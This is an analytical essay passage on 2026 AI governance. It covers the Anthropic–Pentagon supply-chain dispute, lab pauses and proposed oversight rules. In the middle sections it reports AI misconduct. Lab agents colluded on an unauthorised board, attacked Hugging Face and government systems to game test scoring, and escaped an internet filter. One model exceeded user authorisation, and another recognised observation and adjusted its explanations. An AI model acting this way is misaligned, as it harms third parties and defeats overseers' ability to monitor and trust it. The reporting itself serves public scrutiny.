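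The rulings differed partly because the statutes did, but also because the courts disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but allows it to reject a supplier over contract terms. Lin therefore required the government to show that it would have imposed the same measures if Anthropic had kept quiet, and found that it had not done so. The restrictions had existed for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance. In his memorandum, Michael blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal.

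The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. In April, the judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the decision, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The timing gives this view some support, since Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied it to the contract term. Lin answered that the dispute was already public by then, because Amodei had published a long essay on the subject in January and discussed it with the New York Times on 12 February.

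Lin's argument about motive is more convincing. If the dispute had only been about a contract term, Hegseth could have stopped buying Claude, as she agreed he was free to do. A contract dispute does not explain why every agency from the Treasury to the housing regulator had to stop as well, or why Hegseth tried to bar military suppliers from unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower measure that applied only to the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to explain as a reaction to the contract talks.

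The majority's evidence of danger was thin. It relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a military operation would break its terms. The California record makes both look less serious. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem promptly. The claim about the operation came from a comment an unnamed executive made to another contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, also notes that the court counted Anthropic's concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy against it, as if disagreement were a security risk.

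### The end of Pentagon use and the appeal

After the two rulings, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon. Military contractors can still use Claude for unrelated business, and according to Mondaq they have to remove it from defence work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. By mid-October, according to Steptoe, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

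The military was slow to stop using Claude. It used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. About eight months after the designation, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". On 20 November Michael was less definite. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not doing so for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses.

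Michael also said that Anthropic forbade using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. Those restrictions are broader than the two in the court record, so he was either describing terms that Anthropic had offered to drop or overstating the dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the original decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept when two federal courts disagree about whether the government retaliated against a company for its speech.

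Courts usually refuse such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take this one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

### Who should decide what is lawful

There is a better case for the Pentagon's position than Hegseth made in his posts. Voters choose the president and Congress, who answer for how the country fights, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations its product may support, a private company has gained some control over foreign policy, and the next company to use that control may have worse judgement or a foreign investor to please. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that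 a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful uses after the sale.

For example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If his account is accurate, this was a bad proposal, because an officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

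A model that refuses a request during an operation is also a danger in itself, even if refusals are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, and that an operation involves 500 requests. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A commander would reasonably call that unreliable, but the same calculation supports Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. If a model misidentifies one target in a thousand and makes 500 targeting decisions with nobody checking them, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is also 39%. Worry about a model failing at a critical moment led Anthropic toward keeping people involved and the Pentagon toward removing restrictions.

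The danger that a model might refuse a military request does not justify singling out Anthropic. Other labs also train their models to decline some requests, and the Pentagon tests models before using them in operations. If Claude refused too often, the military could have chosen another model. Hegseth's own strategy requires AI systems whose parts the military can replace quickly, which should limit the harm from any one supplier's refusals.

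"Any lawful use" is also a weak limit because the law places few restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. American agencies can buy data about people's movements from commercial brokers in circumstances where they would need a warrant to collect it themselves, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a profile of every citizen. The main limit on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore leaves the Pentagon to set many of its own limits.

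The democratic argument would be much stronger if Congress had debated and approved these uses. Instead, the executive branch decided alone, then punished a company that disagreed. But Anthropic is not a dependable substitute for Congress either. It can change its restrictions whenever it likes, as it did when it loosened its terms for the government, so the public would be relying on the same kind of voluntary promise that has failed elsewhere.

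The ruling may discourage caution at other companies. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials asked the court in October to reconsider. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, so they had political reasons to object, but their point about incentives is still sound. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would now be a supply chain risk too.

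The most reasonable division is probably for the government to decide what the armed forces may do and for a company to decide what it will sell. Under that arrangement, the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic in February, and the public would have learned that one supplier thought its product unfit for two purposes. The designation went further and penalized the company for refusing.

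### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it shared Anthropic's two concerns and had addressed them in the contract. The contract barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons on their own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept its own technical safeguards around the models.

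In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his opinion deserves less weight. OpenAI did get more on paper than a bare "any lawful use" clause would have given it. But its limit on autonomous weapons depends on the Pentagon's own policy, so loosening that policy would also loosen the contract. Outsiders also cannot see how the Pentagon uses the models on classified networks.

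xAI apparently asked for less. It reportedly accepted all lawful uses, including on classified systems. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, discuss the Pentagon's plan to put Grok, xAI's model, on both classified and unclassified networks, which Hegseth had announced at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. On safety, then, the Pentagon was at ease with the lab that has the weakest risk framework of the five and fell out with the one that has the strongest.

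Google reportedly agreed in the spring to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. Reportedly, the contract says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no power to veto an operation. If those reports are accurate, Google accepted a statement of intent about the kind of work it had flatly ruled out until February 2025.

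These agreements suggest that one firm was cautious, rather than the industry as a whole. The clearest support for Anthropic inside the other labs came from employees. The docket in Washington lists a brief from OpenAI and Google staff, writing in a personal capacity, but none from either company. Four technology trade associations also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, though their members had an obvious commercial interest in limiting the government's power to blacklist suppliers.

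Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence of caution because the company knew it was risking much more than the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and the contract's maximum is about a quarter of 1% of that. But Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei refused, which put billions of dollars of other business at risk. Few careless companies would have taken that risk over two contract terms they could not enforce. Anthropic may have expected the refusal to attract customers and recruits who admired it, but it could hardly have counted on recovering billions that way.

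Anthropic's caution was also narrow, as Amodei objected to only two military uses of AI. The company had allowed its models to support offensive cyber operations and was willing to give up nearly every other restriction. The military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and Anthropic did not withdraw from the contract.

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of both uses but did not prevent either one, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers whose terms were easier to accept. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because its competitors were willing to sell. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two restrictions, he would have had to compromise, use weaker models or try to compel several companies at once.

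## Models withheld, training paused and how governments responded

Anthropic's refusal to drop two contract terms was one of several decisions in 2026 to restrict frontier AI despite the drawbacks. From April to November, labs withheld models from customers, stopped training and postponed work on a new model, and the US government forced one lab's models off the market. Several of these decisions followed accidents caused by the labs' own systems.

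| Case in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | What came first | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | About two months, until a version with more safeguards | Tests showing strong hacking ability | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | All customer access | 19 days | A claim that someone had got round the safeguards | US Commerce Department |
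| OpenAI's latest models, August | Some training | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's riskier tests and training, August | Outside cyber tests and some training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Most training, testing and use with tools | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | An agent that got past internet restrictions | OpenAI |
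| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A public release planned for October | Shelved | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI |
| The next Claude model, November | Start of pre-training | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic |

### One model held back and two switched off

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a lab restraining itself before anything had publicly gone wrong. The model could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and in April Anthropic limited access to selected organisations. Other customers waited about two months. In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic routed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model instead. Claude Mythos 5, the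 same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, had a more limited release, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic's decision to wait is fairly strong evidence of caution. No law required it, and the company gave up two months of general sales of its best product. Public models had caught up by July, so the product's lead was brief. The evidence would be stronger if a general release had carried no legal risk for Anthropic. A company that sold such a tool to everybody could expect lawsuits if a customer used it in an attack, so some careless firms would have waited too.

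Fable 5's suspension was different because the government ordered it. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anybody abroad or any foreign citizen in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for every customer that evening to be sure of complying.

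In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company's claim that it could jailbreak Mythos (get round its safeguards) had alarmed officials. According to the official, they asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, and when that failed, Lutnick sent the letter. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

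Anthropic complied but disagreed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

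Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government never published its evidence. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers had access again from the next day. In return, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, Anthropic pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with officials on standards for future models. These terms are too vague to show whether there had been a serious flaw. The official's other reason, that the government needed time to protect its own systems, was better and would have applied even if nobody had found a jailbreak.

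Export controls did not fit the danger because they apply to foreigners. An American criminal could have gone on using Fable 5 if Anthropic had sorted its customers by nationality. The National Law Review calls this the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order on frontier models that avoided licensing, which David Sacks had secured, according to Axios. The Commerce Department's action in June punished Anthropic for having restrictions that were too weak, three months after the Pentagon had punished it for keeping restrictions on its models.

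The episode still counts in the government's favour on one point. Officials asked the lab with the strongest reputation for caution to pause a release, and it refused. The government then took a widely used frontier model away from its customers because of a possible danger, which no lab's risk framework had done that year. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sam Altman said in late June that the model would go first to partners the administration had approved. In both cases the company bore most of the burden, and the officials gave up very little.

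### Break-ins during the labs' own tests

The summer's accidents happened while labs were testing how dangerous their models were. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

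Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Agents also got into computer systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

Anthropic reported its own cases on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news service, three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers. In April, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public while one of its own test environments could reach other organisations' systems. Meta reported an incident in August, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

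The labs run these tests because their risk frameworks call for them, which makes the harm awkward for both sides of the dispute. A lab that never tested its agents for hacking would have avoided this accident, but it would also know less about what it was selling. That is a reason to test, but it does not excuse connecting the tests to the internet. Most laboratories isolate dangerous experiments as a basic precaution, and the companies had years to adopt the same practice.

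### The pauses that followed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*. On 3 September, less than two months after the attack, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its critical level for cyberattacks. The public version refuses advanced cyberattack requests.

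The August measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

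Anthropic responded to its incidents on a similar scale. At the end of August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". That is probably true, but nearly any lab would pause after its software had attacked another company. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach by mid-September, and carrying on unchanged would have risked a worse accident. Many careless labs would also have paused, so by the earlier calculation an observer should learn little more from these pauses than from a published framework.

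The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence of caution, because the harm was still only a possibility. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what its users had authorised. A company that cared only about revenue could have released it with a warning, as software firms often do. But OpenAI made the decision eight days after the latest incident, while the press, the Senate and its own government were watching. The delay was also short, as Gray Swan's tracker already had results for GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

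### Six weeks without a new accident

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027 to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small research projects continued in the meantime, and Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

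Besides the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to safety work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some team leaders. It now runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Nobody outside the company knows how serious they were, but the number suggests that its security had been weaker than its reputation implied.

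Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). For a lab four months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is about a third of the lead. The model in the earlier example, expected to earn $5 billion a year, would bring in about $575 million in that time. The company would lose most of that revenue only if the model arrived six weeks late and customers didn't buy the older one instead.

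Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. They had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before. This rise may be partly because Amodei also described how Claude had helped Anthropic replace software it used to buy, which sent down the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday. Even so, a delay is weaker evidence of a company's commitment to safety if it raises the company's share price.

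Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it became better at spotting misuse. But it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. A pause that begins just after a release, before pre-training of the next model has started, may have little effect for some time.

Some critics doubt that there was any restraint. A post reproduced by Hot Air (2026), a conservative opinion site, accused Anthropic of missing its own schedule and "rebranding" the delay as morality. Outsiders cannot rule this out, since only Anthropic knew its schedule. The transfer of more than 100 staff is harder to explain that way, because a company hiding an ordinary delay would want them to keep working on capabilities. Of the restraints labs chose for themselves in 2026, this one and the withholding of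 Mythos Preview are the best evidence of caution, since neither directly followed an accident. However, Amodei describes the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and in February the company had withdrawn the commitment that would have covered this case.

### What the labs asked governments to do

In September Amodei proposed a plan for slowing AI development, the idea behind the July employees' letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. That attack caused little damage, but he thought that within six to 12 months a more capable group might take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

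He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for bank supervisors. Labs in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law restricts cooperation between competitors. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI pledged to match it.

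Amodei also explained why he had not asked for this in 2023, when others wanted a pause. He wrote that models were then too weak to teach researchers much, and that studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a reasonable point, but he accepted in his Senate testimony that year that a substantial slowdown might be necessary, so he saw some value in going slower.

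By November he was asking for a law. His five principles, in the second essay, were these:

- Labs would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outsiders whom they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and officials could block training, internal use or release.
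- Every frontier lab would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A lab would wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decided so, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- An agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching safeguards.

He wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions are evidence against the charge that he was seeking a lenient rule for his own industry, since companies that want one usually ask for the opposite.

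The waiting period is the most novel proposal, and a little arithmetic shows what it would do. Suppose that building a new model takes 120 days, and that each model then helps to build its successor in half the time. These numbers are invented. The whole series takes

120 + 60 + 30 + 15 + … = 240 days

so in principle any number of generations could follow within eight months, leaving no time for anybody to study them. If a lab must wait *w* days before each model may help with the next, there can be no more than 365 ÷ *w* generations in a year. A 90-day wait allows four and a 60-day wait six. Anthropic's own trial, which bars a new frontier model from such work for 14 days, would allow 26. Two weeks gives researchers some time to examine a model, but it would hardly restrain a runaway process. Anthropic presumably chose the shorter period because its rivals would not be waiting at all.

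thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they have teeth. Major labs already test their models before release, so a rule that they must do so changes little unless somebody else decides what counts as failing. He also fears that Meta or xAI could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed nothing. He points out that Anthropic itself has one framework for California's law and another that it actually follows. And he thinks that the promise of access for embedded evaluators has not been fully kept, partly because labs have trade secrets to protect. If so, the step that Amodei offered as proof of good faith is already weaker than he described.

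On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they explain the shared limits they were asking for. They believe that even a system that shares human values could slip out of control if nobody could follow what it was doing. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to do so.

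To measure progress towards the limits, OpenAI suggests a number called perplexity, together with other tests. It records how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A lower score means a better predictor. A model that gave each correct word a probability of one half would score 2, and one that gave each a probability of one quarter would score 4. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that labs' scores are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI will publish its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them because it calculates them with internal code.

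The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4%, down from 18.8% for its predecessor, but its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to Tom's Hardware, the model began to recognise when it was being observed and adjusted its explanations. The lower rate is less reassuring because testers can see less of the reasoning behind the model's behaviour.

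OpenAI's proposal lacks what would make it binding. It does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check that labs respected it, or what the penalty would be for breaking it, according to the same Diario TI article. It also gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants public officials to have the power to block a model. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national regulation in September, so its November proposal was in this respect a step back towards agreements among companies.

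### What governments answered

President Trump's position did not change much. In late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, a few days after saying that the United States would not put on the brakes. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI.

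*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to access systems without authorization. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The signatories accepted that lawmakers might eventually write these measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves.

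These controls resemble those that banks and listed companies use for their accounts, and they respond directly to the summer's accidents. They also cover Meta and xAI, which had offered less than their rivals. As at Seoul, a government persuaded the companies that had offered less to promise roughly what the leaders had volunteered. But the accord sets no threshold above which a company must stop, and each company hires its own auditor.

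Trump signed an order on the term "super intelligence" the same day, but it did not change any lab's duties. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it.

The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it would monitor its models' alignment. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. These dates are more than the White House obtained in 2023, but they have the same weakness as the Seoul deadline, because nobody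 faces a penalty for missing them.

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. This is the only federal response that could end in a penalty, if the commission found that a company had misled the public about its safety. But it is doubtful that the investigation was a response to the summer's events, because Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

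Trump's talks with Xi Jinping produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the United States announced on 25 September. Amodei praised the channel, which would be one of the first things either country would want if a lab's agents attacked a system in the other. Beijing did not welcome Amodei's own plan. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air. The reaction is not surprising, since the essay combined an offer of cooperation on safety with a demand to keep American chips from China. It is weak evidence of how China views the risk itself, because China's own governance framework warns of recursive self-improvement.

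Congress may be more receptive after Democrats take control in January 2027. Anthropic published its five principles in anticipation of that change, according to the Bulgarian report. A bill would still need the president's signature.

### Were the labs writing rules for their rivals?

Both opponents and supporters of strict AI rules have raised the charge of regulatory capture. David Sacks fears that licensing would entrench the largest labs and wants fewer rules. Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, wants strong rules but does not want the companies to write them. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but warned against letting them form "a safety cartel". He prefers something like the EU's AI Act, in which public authorities set the duties.

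Mozilla estimated in a September report that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of the open-weight models are Chinese and much cheaper. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" for American labs to ask for slower progress, though she also believes they are sincerely worried about safety.

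The details of Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge. A waiting period for models well beyond the current frontier restrains whichever lab is ahead, while a lab that is behind can keep using its own models freely until it catches up. Anthropic is therefore asking to be slowed first if it is leading, but it would gain if it is behind, and some of his critics assume this is why he wrote the essay. The commercial interest is plainer in his support for tighter controls on chips for China, which would hold back cheap Chinese competitors without costing Anthropic anything.

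Hot Air makes the more specific accusation, which lawmakers could check, that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated draft legislation defining a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, when today's leading models use about 10²⁷. The EU also uses 10²⁵, so Anthropic may simply have copied it. A threshold at 1% of the frontier would cover many smaller developers, even though Amodei insists that his proposals apply "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies. If he means that, Anthropic should be willing to accept a higher threshold.

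The site also argues that the available evaluators come from the same small community as Anthropic's founders, so outside audits would mean Anthropic's friends inspecting its competitors. The article pads this argument with gossip, but the concern is real, because METR, which now evaluates labs, helped invent the type of policy that Anthropic adopted. Amodei responds that evaluators could come from the government or be licensed by it. That would address the objection if officials chose the evaluators, but the shortage of qualified people outside the industry makes this difficult.

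Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, had a different objection, reported by Freedom Bunker, that Amodei worries a lot about aligning AI but hardly at all about the officials who could switch it off. The Fable 5 order illustrates the danger, because officials acted on a claim they never published. Anthropic replied at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure. It has kept that position despite being the first company harmed by a cruder version of the power. A firm that only wanted protection from competitors might not have done so.

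Anthropic went two months without general sales of Mythos and several weeks without parts of its training programme, and it delayed a new model by six weeks. Companies usually give up less than that for the sake of lobbying, which is evidence against the capture theory. Google, by contrast, has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its managers said in September that it was "seeing all these early signs" of recursive self-improvement. A company seeking only an advantage would have done better to copy Google and not publish essays. OpenAI's sacrifices are weaker evidence, because it made nearly all of them after its agents had done harm.

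The labs' appeals also rest on accidents that their own products caused. Amodei called on every lab to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, which is responsible but also turns one company's negligence into an argument for an industry-wide rule. Even without a rule, OpenAI could have isolated its test from the internet and noticed within a week that its own agents were attacking somebody. A law could have punished the failure and perhaps made it less likely, and governments deserve some blame for having none that clearly applied. But the companies chose to run these tests at this speed, and the people at Hugging Face who had to deal with the attack had no say in that.

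According to Mascellino, three signatories of the accord have disclosed such incidents: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google and xAI are not among them, perhaps because their tests are better isolated or because they have not looked as hard at what their agents were doing.
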